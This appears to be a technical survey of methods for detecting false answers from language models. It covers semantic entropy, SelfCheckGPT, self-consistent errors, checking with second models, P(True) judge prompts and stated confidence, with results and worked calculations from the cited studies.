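Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and it is zero when one outcome is certain. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, illustrate why entropy calculated over exact wordings can mislead. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy is still 0.94, although the model now gives Paris 90% of the time. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers before calculating the entropy lowers it to 0.33.

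To measure agreement automatically, a program has to work out which answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as equivalent if each entails the other. The program first attaches the question to both answers, because an answer like "Paris" makes a claim only when read with its question, such as "What is the capital of France?"

The grouping then goes through the samples in order:

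1. The first sample starts a group.
2. The program compares the next sample with one member of each existing group, checking entailment in both directions.
3. If both checks succeed, the sample joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until every sample has a group.

Ten samples need at most 45 comparisons, when no two match, and far fewer when most of them agree. The semantic entropy is

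SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where the sum runs over the groups and p(c) is the probability of group c. The original version adds up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in the group. A simpler, discrete version uses the share of samples in the group, so it needs only text.

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The discrete version gives

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

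Semantic entropy is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. The next table compares semantic entropy with the majority answer's agreement score, which is the share of samples in the largest group.

| Group sizes | Largest group's share | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
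| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 |
| ten groups of 1 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The three middle rows have the same agreement score, but entropy also depends on how the remaining answers are spread. This can be a drawback as well as an advantage. A 6–4 split has lower entropy than six matching answers and four stray ones, yet it may be more worrying because the model has a strong second candidate.

Semantic entropy also gives every sampled answer to a question the same score. If a user received the answer that only one sample in ten supports, its agreement score would be 0.1, but its semantic entropy would be 0.90, the same as for the majority answer. A system that checks replies already sent therefore loses information if it uses semantic entropy alone.

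Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters, drawing ten samples per question. The AUROC was 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a paragraph it is given. On TriviaQA, the samples, sorted by meaning, formed 3.9 groups on average for questions the model got wrong and 1.9 for those it got right. Counting the groups alone gave an AUROC of 0.79, so the entropy formula added a little to the count.

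### The Nature study

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) later ran a larger test, published in *Nature* as *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They aimed to catch what they call confabulations, meaning false answers that are also arbitrary. For example, given the same prompt asking for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. The term excludes lies, as well as errors that a model has learned from its training data and repeats consistently.

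The researchers used six models, all from 2023: three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral 7B Instruct. Each model answered 400 test questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and elementary maths problems. The prompt asked for one short sentence. Some sets come with passages that contain the answers, but the researchers withheld these passages because the models made too few errors with them.

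For each question, the researchers sampled one answer from the model at a temperature of 0.1 and tested whether each detector could predict if that answer was wrong. They sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 1 to measure the entropy, using GPT-3.5 to determine which of these entailed each other. The table shows the average AUROC over the 30 pairings of model and question set.

| Detector | What it uses | AUROC |
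|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten samples, grouped by meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Ten samples in the prompt, and up to 20 judged examples | 0.698 |
| Plain entropy | Token probabilities of the samples, with no grouping | 0.691 |
| Trained regression | The model's final internal state, and labelled answers | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy led by about nine points without needing labelled answers, and its average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The regression, a simple kind of probe, did even worse when the researchers trained it on one question set and tested it on another. The discrete version of semantic entropy performed about as well as the full one, so a user who sees only text loses very little performance.

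The AUROC counts every kind of error, including the consistent ones that semantic entropy cannot detect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard it as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. The 0.790 figure is still the relevant one for detecting false answers, whatever their cause.

The comparison with P(True) may not carry over to stronger models. Semantic entropy used GPT-3.5 to group the answers, while P(True) relied on the small models to judge their own answers. P(True) also seemed to improve with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues thought it might become more competitive for very capable models on subjects they understand well.

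They also tried the discrete version on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people. Whole biographies are hard to compare because one sample may discuss a person's family and another their work, so they split the texts into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of fresh answers to those questions. This gave a higher AUROC than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. But once they had discarded the most suspect 20% of claims, P(True) was slightly better at choosing which others to discard.

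### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Decoding Memories*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared semantic entropy with SelfCheckGPT on two of the same older models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Semantic entropy had the higher AUROC on all four question sets for both models, ranging from 0.77 to 0.86, while SelfCheckGPT ranged from 0.61 to 0.75. The questions had short answers, which suit semantic entropy, whereas SelfCheckGPT was designed for longer texts. Discrete semantic entropy never scored more than 0.003 below the full version.

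A test on smaller models gave a much worse result. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on 150 questions, for a total of 600 answers, and drew five samples for each. Semantic entropy was slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones, the opposite of what a detector needs. After Cherif reversed the score, its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than guessing, and a user without labelled answers wouldn't know to reverse it.

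Cherif suggests that small models converge on common misconceptions when they are wrong and vary their wording when they are right. The results by question set don't fit this explanation well. On TruthfulQA, which is built around misconceptions, the original score did slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.55). The reversal was strongest on a set of school science questions (AUROC 0.30), but only 5 of its 200 answers were false.

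*HalluScan* also tested a claim-based measure of agreement. It splits each sample into claims and, for each pair of samples, divides the number of claims they share by the number of distinct claims across both. If one sample contains claims A, B and C and another contains A, B and D, they share two claims out of four, so their overlap is 0.5. The detector averages this overlap over all pairs and subtracts the result from 1.

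Claim overlap had an AUROC of 0.638 over all 600 answers, which is hard to interpret because 93% of the answers were false in one question set and 2.5% in another. A detector can score well on this mixture partly by telling the sets apart. Within the sets, the AUROC was 0.68 on TruthfulQA, 0.64 on real search queries and 0.93 on the school science questions, though the last figure is based on the same five false answers.

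These tests don't show how well semantic entropy works on current models. One used models from 2023, the other used very small models, and neither included a reasoning model.

### Where the comparison goes wrong

Besides missing false answers that a model repeats, these methods can fail because the program compares the answers badly.

Answers can differ in detail without conflicting. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the program put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer. With two samples in one group and one in the other, the entropy is 0.64.

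A looser comparison avoids this but may treat different answers as the same. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) prompt a model to check only whether two answers name the same entity, such as a person or place, and to ignore dates and numbers. That would stop the program from treating 1998 and 1 October 1998 as different answers. But when a question asks for a date, a model that followed the instruction literally could also match 1998 with 1989.

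The program can also judge paraphrases to be different. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found that their classifier judged equivalence correctly 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Even a small error rate matters over many comparisons. Suppose the classifier fails to recognise 7% of paraphrases, independently of one another, and a model gives the same answer in ten different wordings. The chance that all nine later answers join the first one's group is 0.93⁹, or about 52%. Otherwise, at least one answer forms a separate group, which raises the entropy from 0 to 0.33 or more. Real answers often repeat the same wording, so the problem should usually be smaller.

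Long answers are difficult to compare using either entailment or overall similarity. Two biographies that agree on nine facts and disagree on the tenth don't entail each other, so semantic entropy treats them as different answers. Ten long samples will often form ten groups, giving an entropy of 2.30 however many errors they contain. An overall similarity score, by contrast, barely changes when one date is wrong. SelfCheckGPT narrows the comparison to sentences, but as Manakul and colleagues acknowledge, a single sentence can contain both true and false information.

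SelfCheckGPT's prompt can also count omission as disagreement. If a biography correctly mentions someone's first job but most of the samples leave it out, the samples don't support the sentence, so it gets a high score. Rarely mentioned facts will therefore tend to look false even when the model gets them right.

Finally, a question can have several right answers. A model asked to name a moon of Jupiter might answer Io, Europa, Ganymede and Callisto equally often. Its semantic entropy would be ln 4, or 1.39, which is higher than for the 6–3–1 split above, even though every answer is right. Better grouping can't fix this, because the answers mean different things. The detector has to use a narrower question or check each answer separately.

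### Sampling what comes next

*Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* adds a different kind of sample: the detecting model writes four possible next sentences, which are added to the prompt that judges the original one. False sentences in the GPT-3 biographies tended to come before more false sentences, so what a model writes next may help show whether the sentence before it is false. The method doesn't need access to the model that wrote the text.

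The table gives the average AUROC over six datasets, for SelfCheckGPT and for a prompt that just asks whether the sentence is accurate.

| Detecting model | Direct question | With next sentences | SelfCheckGPT | With next sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.689 | 0.711 | 0.735 | 0.748 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.599 | 0.632 | 0.694 | 0.724 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.674 | 0.694 | 0.667 | 0.673 |

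The next sentences helped every time, but only by about half a point to three points. One sentence takes far fewer tokens than a whole alternative text, and in some cases, drawing fewer full texts and more next sentences matched the original method's AUROC with fewer tokens. For Qwen, asking directly did slightly better than SelfCheckGPT, so the full samples added nothing.

### Reusing computation

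Samples often begin with the same words. Several answers to a question about the capital of Brazil may start with "The capital of Brazil is" and differ only afterwards. Gao and colleagues found that over 70% of pairs of answers from Llama 2 7B shared an opening. Their method stores the computation for earlier answers and reuses it as long as a new answer matches an earlier one. It also makes the choice of unimportant words less random, so more of the answers overlap.

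The advertised speedup is up to three times, and the measured speedups were between 1.9 and 2.8 times. AUROC, averaged over the detectors tested, fell by at most half a point on any question set and sometimes rose. In one case, though, SelfCheckGPT lost five points, on Mistral's answers to SQuAD, a set of general-knowledge questions.

The method requires control over how the model runs, so customers who can only send prompts to a company's model can't use it. It would probably save less computation with reasoning models, because the reuse stops when two samples diverge, and long chains of thought are likely to diverge early. Another way to reduce computation is to train a probe that predicts semantic entropy from a single answer.

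### Declining when fewer than half the samples agree

Altinisik and colleagues tested a rule for withholding answers as a baseline for a training method. The model answers once at a temperature of 0 and then several more times at a temperature of 1. A language model is prompted to compare each new answer with the first. If at least half of the new answers support the first answer, the system returns it, and otherwise it declines to answer. The table shows the rule's effect on TriviaQA for four of the eight models, as percentages of all questions.

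| Model | Right answers before | Right answers after | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.0 | 74.0 | 22.0 | 11.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.8 | 72.8 | 23.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9 | 58.4 | 14.8 | 2.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 55.5 | 14.8 | 40.5 | 1.7 |

For Gemma 2 9B, the rule removed about half of the wrong answers and only three percentage points of right ones. For Qwen 2.5 3B, it removed nearly all the wrong answers but also almost three quarters of the right ones. About 90% of the answers Qwen still gave were right, so the rule acted like a cutoff set far too strictly.

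Altinisik and colleagues suspect the comparison step is the cause, because the smaller Qwen and Llama models often failed to judge consistency reliably. If a model recognises only 40% of true matches, it will usually count fewer than half of its samples as matching, even when they all give the same answer. They suggest using a more capable model for the comparison.

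## False answers that a model repeats every time

Agreement measures how stable an answer is, and a false answer can be as stable as a true one. For example, a model that has learned from thousands of web pages the myth that people use only 10% of their brains may repeat it in every sample, just as it repeats that Paris is the capital of France. Both answers then have an agreement of 1 and a semantic entropy of 0, so a detector that uses only these numbers can't distinguish them.

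TruthfulQA collects questions that invite misconceptions of this kind. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 older open models several versions of each prompt from TruthfulQA and from Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. In the six models they report in most detail, the answer changed at least once on 17–23% of TruthfulQA questions and 31–61% of Med-HALT questions. Most TruthfulQA errors stayed the same across all versions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the TruthfulQA versions only reordered the worked examples in the prompt, while the Med-HALT versions shuffled the answer options.

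Ganesh and colleagues also checked what affects four detection scores, including one modelled on SelfCheckGPT. On TruthfulQA, none of the four differed significantly between right and wrong answers, but all four differed between stable and unstable ones. They conclude that such detectors pick up consistency and not correctness. That conclusion is too strong for their other two question sets, where six of the eight comparisons separated right answers from wrong ones.

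### Stable false answers and unstable true ones

*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses two examples from ChatGPT to show that checking whether repeated answers agree can miss false answers and flag correct ones. ChatGPT kept giving the wrong answer when asked whether pi is smaller than 3.2, and a detector based on agreement would accept that answer. When asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, it answered correctly at a temperature of 0 but often incorrectly at a higher temperature, so the detector could flag the correct answer.

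Models' correct answers often seem to be inconsistent on benchmarks where the models do poorly. The models that Ganesh and colleagues tested on TruthfulQA and Med-HALT were right about 25–30% of the time, but consistently right on only 15–20% of questions.

Checking for agreement works best on errors that vary between attempts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes asking the open model DeepSeek-V3 for a date, with the instruction to respond only if it knew the answer. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

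### How common self-consistent errors are

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, use the term "self-consistent error" for a false answer that a model gives every time. In their test, the model answers once at a temperature of 0 and 15 more times at a temperature of 0.5. A program then checks whether all 16 answers mean the same thing, using entailment in both directions. A false answer counts as a self-consistent error if they do, and as an inconsistent error if even one sample differs.

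The result depends on the temperature. Suppose a model gives a one-token false answer 90% of the time at a temperature of 1, and has only one alternative. The chance that 15 samples all match is 0.9¹⁵, or 21%. At a temperature of 0.5, the false answer's probability rises to 98.8%, and the chance that all 15 match rises to 83%. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues call self-consistent would therefore vary at a higher temperature, but so would some true answers.

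They counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine models: five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four of Llama 3.1 and 3.2, from 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models got larger, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models get larger. If a small model makes 300 inconsistent errors and 60 self-consistent ones, 17% of its errors are self-consistent. If a larger model makes 90 inconsistent errors and the same 60 self-consistent ones, the share is 40%.

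A steady count doesn't necessarily mean that large models repeat the same false answers as small ones. A larger model may correct some of them but repeat a single wrong answer to other questions, where a smaller model's answers would have varied. Tan and colleagues don't establish the causes, but suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training.

Their models date from 2024, and none are reasoning models. Ding's results for GPT-4.1 showed a similar pattern on harder questions. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who tested the model got a confidently wrong result, meaning that at least 80% of the 50 samples gave the same answer and at most 30% were right. Ding cautions that a few of the questions seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer marked as correct.

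### Detecting each kind of error

Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on two sets of answers for each pairing of model and question source. One set contained only self-consistent errors and the other only inconsistent ones. Both sets had the same number of errors and the same number of true answers. The study used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the average AUROC over the eight pairings, with the range in brackets.

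| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 (0.82–0.92) | 0.46 (0.36–0.54) |
| Average token probability | 0.75 (0.65–0.86) | 0.56 (0.46–0.63) |
| P(True) | 0.79 (0.67–0.85) | 0.66 (0.53–0.75) |
| Probe trained on the other question source | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) | 0.75 (0.69–0.79) |
| Probe trained on the same question source | 0.91 (0.86–0.96) | 0.81 (0.75–0.86) |

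On self-consistent errors, semantic entropy goes from one of the best detectors to slightly worse than guessing. This follows almost automatically from how the researchers chose the errors. Every false answer in the set had samples that all agreed, so its entropy should be about 0, the lowest possible value. A true answer can therefore only tie with it or be scored as more likely to be false. If 90% of the true answers also have an entropy of 0 and the other 10% have more, the AUROC is ½ × 0.9, or 0.45. Small departures, including the two results above 0.5, could arise if the researchers computed entropy from a fresh set of samples.

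The selection also inflates semantic entropy's score on the other set, where every error has at least one sample that disagrees. The results for P(True) and the probes are more informative because they don't follow from the definition. Both methods are less accurate on self-consistent errors but still do better than chance, so the model's activations and its judgement of its own answer contain some information that repeated answers don't.

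### What this means for ordinary test sets

Most test sets mix the two kinds of error. AUROC is an average over pairs of one false and one true answer, so if a share *s* of the false answers are self-consistent and the true answers are similar in both sets,

AUROC = (1 − *s*) × AUROC on inconsistent errors + *s* × AUROC on self-consistent errors

The next table applies this to the averages above. The result for the probe is only approximate because Tan and colleagues trained the probe separately for each kind of error.

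| Share of errors that are self-consistent | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Probe trained on the other question source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

Semantic entropy does better than P(True) until about a third of the errors are self-consistent, after which P(True) does better. Two studies can therefore rank the same detectors differently just because their models make different kinds of errors. A detector's AUROC can also fall when it is used on a better model that makes fewer inconsistent errors, even though the detector has not changed.

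An AUROC of 0.76 also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Semantic entropy might catch most of the false answers that vary between samples and almost none of those the model repeats every time. A stricter cutoff won't catch the repeated ones, because even a rule that rejects every answer without perfect agreement will accept them. The simplest check for this problem is to measure how often unanimous answers are wrong.

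### Rewording the question

A better formula for measuring agreement between samples is unlikely to catch false answers that a model repeats every time. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) estimated how well any such formula could perform. They trained a small neural network on labelled answers, using the degree to which each pair of samples entailed each other as input. The best existing formulas already came close to the network's AUROC, so doing much better requires information that repeating the same question doesn't provide.

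Rewording the question can reveal a false answer that a model repeats every time. SAC3, a method from Zhang and colleagues, prompts the model for ten rewordings, uses another prompt to discard any that change the meaning, and gets an answer to each remaining one. It then compares each new question and answer with the original pair. The comparison includes the question because "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" means the same as "yes" to "Does 3691 have factors besides 1 and itself?" The score is the share of new pairs that don't match the original.

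In their example, GPT-3.5 repeatedly answered that 3691 is not prime, usually giving 7 and 13 as divisors. When they asked whether 3691 can be divided only by 1 and itself, it correctly answered yes. The table shows how well rewording detected false answers on four sets of questions, measured by AUROC. For the last two rows, they also gave the reworded questions to Guanaco 33B, a smaller open model.

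| What the detector compares | Prime numbers | Senators | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers to the same question | 0.659 | 0.561 | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| Answers to ten rewordings | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Guanaco's answers only | – | – | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| Both models' answers | – | – | 0.870 | 0.772 |

The near-perfect scores come from artificial tests. All the prime-number questions have the answer "yes", all the senator questions have the answer "no", and the researchers wrote the false answers themselves. A model that tends to answer reworded yes-or-no questions correctly will do extremely well on these tests. The gain of about seven points on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, where GPT-3.5 wrote the false answers, is a better guide. Most of the benefit came from the first five rewordings.

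Rewording a question should help most when the error depends on the wording, and much less when the error is a misconception. A model that has learned the myth that people use only 10% of their brains will probably repeat it whether the question is about "how much of the brain people use" or "what share of the brain is active". Ganesh and colleagues' results are consistent with this but don't test it, because they didn't reword the TruthfulQA questions.

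### Asking a second model

A second model may not have learned the same myth. Xue and colleagues found that comparing the subject model's samples with another model's raised the best achievable AUROC, even when the other model was weaker. A weighted average of disagreement among the subject model's samples and disagreement between the two models came close to this higher AUROC.

To save money, they also propose consulting the second model only when the subject model's agreement is in a middle range. This version doesn't check answers with high agreement, so it misses self-consistent errors. Checking unanimous answers instead would address these errors, but could mean checking most answers to easy questions.

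A second model also has to be able to answer questions on the subject. Guanaco improved detection on HotpotQA but did worse than rewording alone on Natural Questions. In a separate test, Guanaco's answers exposed 46% of false answers about senators, and an even smaller model's answers exposed 21%. These rates were low because both models often refused to answer.

Tan and colleagues use the second model differently. It doesn't answer the question but reads the question together with the subject model's answer, and a probe trained on its activations scores that answer. The final score combines this with an ordinary probe's score:

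score = (1 − λ) × subject model's probe + λ × second model's probe

They chose λ, a value between 0 and 1, using held-out questions. The method requires one pass through the second model instead of generating ten or more new answers. On self-consistent errors, it raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 for probes trained on the same question source and from 0.75 to 0.83 for probes trained on the other source.

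The size of the second model mattered more than combining it with the subject model. For Qwen2.5 7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, the ordinary probe scored 0.825. Adding a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised this to 0.845, and adding one with 70 billion raised it to 0.879. The larger Llama's probe scored 0.874 on its own, and with Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best λ was 1, which ignores the subject model's activations. A probe on the second model alone is useful when the subject model is closed, because all it needs from the subject model is text. It still requires labelled answers and access to the second model's weights.

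### When different models make the same mistake

Checking an answer with a second model helps only if the two models don't make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues report encouraging evidence from one pair of models. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors.

Other studies find much more overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other. Random choices would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question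 wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Ding found 50–71% for GPT-4.1 paired with three Claude models, but on only 12 to 15 questions per pair.

These figures conflict less than they seem to because they are percentages of different things. Suppose one model repeats a false answer on each of 100 questions. A second model gets 80 of them right and 20 wrong. It gives the same false answer as the first model on 12 of those 20, and on 10 of those 12 it does so in every sample. The overlap is 10% by Tan and colleagues' measure (10 of 100) and 60% by Kim and colleagues' (12 of 20). Multiple-choice questions also make overlap more likely because they offer only a few wrong answers.

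The most relevant figure for detection is the share *f* of the subject model's false answers that the second model also gives. Comparing the two models' answers can't achieve an AUROC above 1 − *f*/2 on self-consistent errors, because a shared false answer can at best tie with a true answer that both models give. The limit is 0.95 when *f* is 9.6% and 0.80 when *f* is 40%. Tan and colleagues' figure for *f* is probably too low even for their pair of models, because it leaves out false answers that Llama gave in most samples but not all.

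Models in a larger panel also share some errors. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers answer each question once. All four gave the same wrong answer on 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options per question, but on none of the 60 AIME problems. The panel was unanimous on only about 26 of the 198 GPQA questions, though, and six of those answers were wrong. On MMLU-Pro, about 30% of unanimous answers were wrong. The panel's majority answer was right on just 37% of GPQA questions, while Ding measured 63% for one of its members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a smaller selection. Liu's set-up may have lowered the models' accuracy, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

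Some of the overlap on multiple-choice tests may come from the format. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) traces most of the shared pattern of errors on 500 questions from MMLU, another broad knowledge test, to models' preferences for certain answer letters. Both of Kim and colleagues' leaderboards used multiple-choice questions. Evaluators can correct for these preferences by rotating the options and counting an answer as right only if the model picks it in every position. The same study found that two large models flagged Qwen2.5 7B's errors better than 100 of its own samples did, so checking answers with other models can help a lot despite the overlap.

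The choice of second model matters because models from different companies can still make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody had announced a connection between them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to identify such pairs from ordinary text. They measured how much better a program compresses two models' responses together than separately, after correcting for how often each character appears. Among 38 models, the most dissimilar pairs shared about half as much error beyond chance as the most similar ones (0.086 against 0.167, on a scale with a maximum of 1). They didn't test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a better detector.

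## Few-shot prompting: judging an answer after seeing judged examples

Asking a question again can't expose a false answer that the model gives every time, but asking the model to judge that answer sometimes can, as Tan and colleagues' results for P(True) showed. P(True) comes from a judge prompt, which in its simplest form has no examples:

```
Question: What is the capital of Saudi Arabia?
Proposed answer: Jeddah
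Is this answer (A) true or (B) false?
Reply with one letter:
```

A few-shot judge prompt puts several cases of the same form above this one, each with the right letter filled in.

### Turning the verdict into a score

The letter alone gives only a yes-or-no verdict. If token probabilities are available, a detector can get a finer score from the probabilities of the two letters. Some probability usually goes to other tokens, such as a line break, so it helps to divide by the total for the two letters:

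P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.45 and B 0.05 for one answer, and A 0.54 and B 0.36 for another. P(True) is 0.9 for the first answer and 0.6 for the second, because the model leans much more clearly towards "true" on the first. Using p(A) alone would make the second answer look safer. The detector reports 1 − P(True).

Users who see only the model's text can ask for the verdict several times and count how often it is "true". With ten verdicts, only eleven scores are possible, so many answers will tie.

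The other option is stated confidence, where the model writes how confident it is as a number or a phrase such as "almost certain". It can do this along with its answer or later, in a new conversation that shows it the question and the answer. One reply is enough, but the score is limited to the numbers or phrases the model tends to write.

### The first experiments with P(True)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced P(True). The study, done at Anthropic, used four models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Each model answered trivia questions, arithmetic problems and GSM8K maths problems, filled in missing words and wrote short Python programs. It then judged its own answers. Answers to which the largest model gave a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its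 answers overall.

The few-shot prompt put 20 judged examples, drawn at random from the same task, before each case. Kadavath and colleagues compared it with a prompt they call zero-shot, although that prompt contained six general, handwritten examples, three true and three false. They describe this zero-shot prompt as the first one they tried.

The 20 examples mainly improved calibration. They improved AUROC much less, because the largest model already separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well with the handwritten prompt. Its scores with that prompt were poorly calibrated, and almost all its arithmetic answers, right or wrong, got a P(True) above 0.5. For Python programs and GSM8K solutions, which are long, the handwritten prompt seemed to select right answers better than the 20 examples did.

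Kadavath and colleagues also showed the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them. In their example, the question is who the third US president was. The samples include Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe once, and the model has to judge whether Monroe is correct. Seeing the samples improved judgements of short answers significantly and helped less with programs and maths solutions.

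The extra samples give the model information about how well its answers agree, so this version is partly self-consistency inside a judge prompt, and it takes the same compute. It should help little with a false answer that the model gives every time, since all five samples would be the same. It also doesn't necessarily work better than measuring agreement directly. In Farquhar and colleagues' *Nature* study, semantic entropy did better than a P(True) prompt that included ten samples.

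Larger models were better judges in almost all cases. But models of every size judged answers from small models more accurately than answers from large ones. So as a model grows, it gets better at judging, but its own mistakes get harder to spot. In these experiments the improvement in judging was the stronger effect, so larger models were usually better at judging their own answers.

Training a model to be an assistant can make its probabilities too extreme. On multiple-choice tests, Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed this for one such model by raising the temperature to 2.5. For a true-or-false verdict, the same temperature would lower a P(True) of 0.99 to 0.86 and one of 0.90 to 0.71, but it wouldn't change the AUROC.

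### Stated confidence

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested assistant models, most of which didn't provide token probabilities. They compared the confidence a model stated with how often ten sampled answers agreed and how often a repeated judge prompt returned "true". They also asked for several guesses, each with a probability, and used the most probable guess as the answer.

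The table shows their results for ChatGPT. Calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. The other measure is the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the share of questions answered, starting with the most confident answers, so higher is better. Unlike AUROC, this area depends heavily on how many answers are right, and random confidence scores would give an area close to the model's overall accuracy.

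| Score | TriviaQA: error | TriviaQA: area | SciQ: error | SciQ: area | TruthfulQA: error | TruthfulQA: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.140 | 0.869 | 0.256 | 0.752 | 0.451 | 0.418 |
| Share of "true" verdicts | 0.164 | 0.826 | 0.312 | 0.677 | 0.470 | 0.384 |
| Stated confidence, one guess | 0.068 | 0.879 | 0.234 | 0.744 | 0.389 | 0.545 |
| Stated confidence, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.896 | 0.065 | 0.763 | 0.203 | 0.455 |

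Stated confidence was better calibrated than the other scores, but better calibration is weak evidence of better ranking. On SciQ, asking for four guesses instead of one cut the calibration error by almost three quarters but raised the area by only 0.019. On TruthfulQA, the same change nearly halved the error, but the area fell. Part of the change in area may come from different prompts producing different answers.

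The share of "true" verdicts ranked last throughout, perhaps because ChatGPT often gave the same verdict all ten times. The ranking of the other methods depended on the model. For Claude 1 on TriviaQA, agreement had an area of 0.915, compared with 0.839 for stated confidence.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that models mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, though the models' accuracy was much lower. Different wordings of the request reduced the overconfidence, though less so for stronger models, and telling right answers from wrong ones remained difficult. They describe the gap between text-only methods and methods that use the model's probabilities as narrow, giving as an example AUROCs of 0.522 for text-only and 0.605 for probabilities, but 0.522 is barely better than guessing.

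Ties are still a problem with newer models. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked Gemma 4 31B for a confidence from 0 to 100 on MMLU-Pro questions, and it replied 100 more than 98% of the time. At least half of the answers were wrong, so even if every lower number had been given to a wrong answer, the AUROC would have been only about 0.52.

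Another problem with phrases is that somebody has to decide what number each one stands for. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human ratings of 115 phrases and used them to convert the phrases in models' answers into numbers. The resulting score beat chance in seven of eight pairings of model and question set, and was worse than chance in the eighth, GPT-4o on GSM8K.

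Duan and colleagues then fitted a value for each phrase to labelled answers from the models. With these values, a single answer gave results comparable to methods that need several samples. Fitting can improve AUROC because it can change the order of the phrases, for example if a model is right more often when it writes "likely" than when it writes "very likely". Rescaling numbers from 0 to 100 can't change their order. Like a trained detector, the fitted method needs labels.

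### Confidence and the decision to answer

Kumaran's main experiment tested whether a model's stated confidence is an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. The model first answered a question and stated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose either to give it to an imaginary user or to reply "I don't know". The same confidence score could be measured by two AUROCs, one for how well it separated right answers from wrong ones and one for how well it separated answers the model gave from those it withheld.

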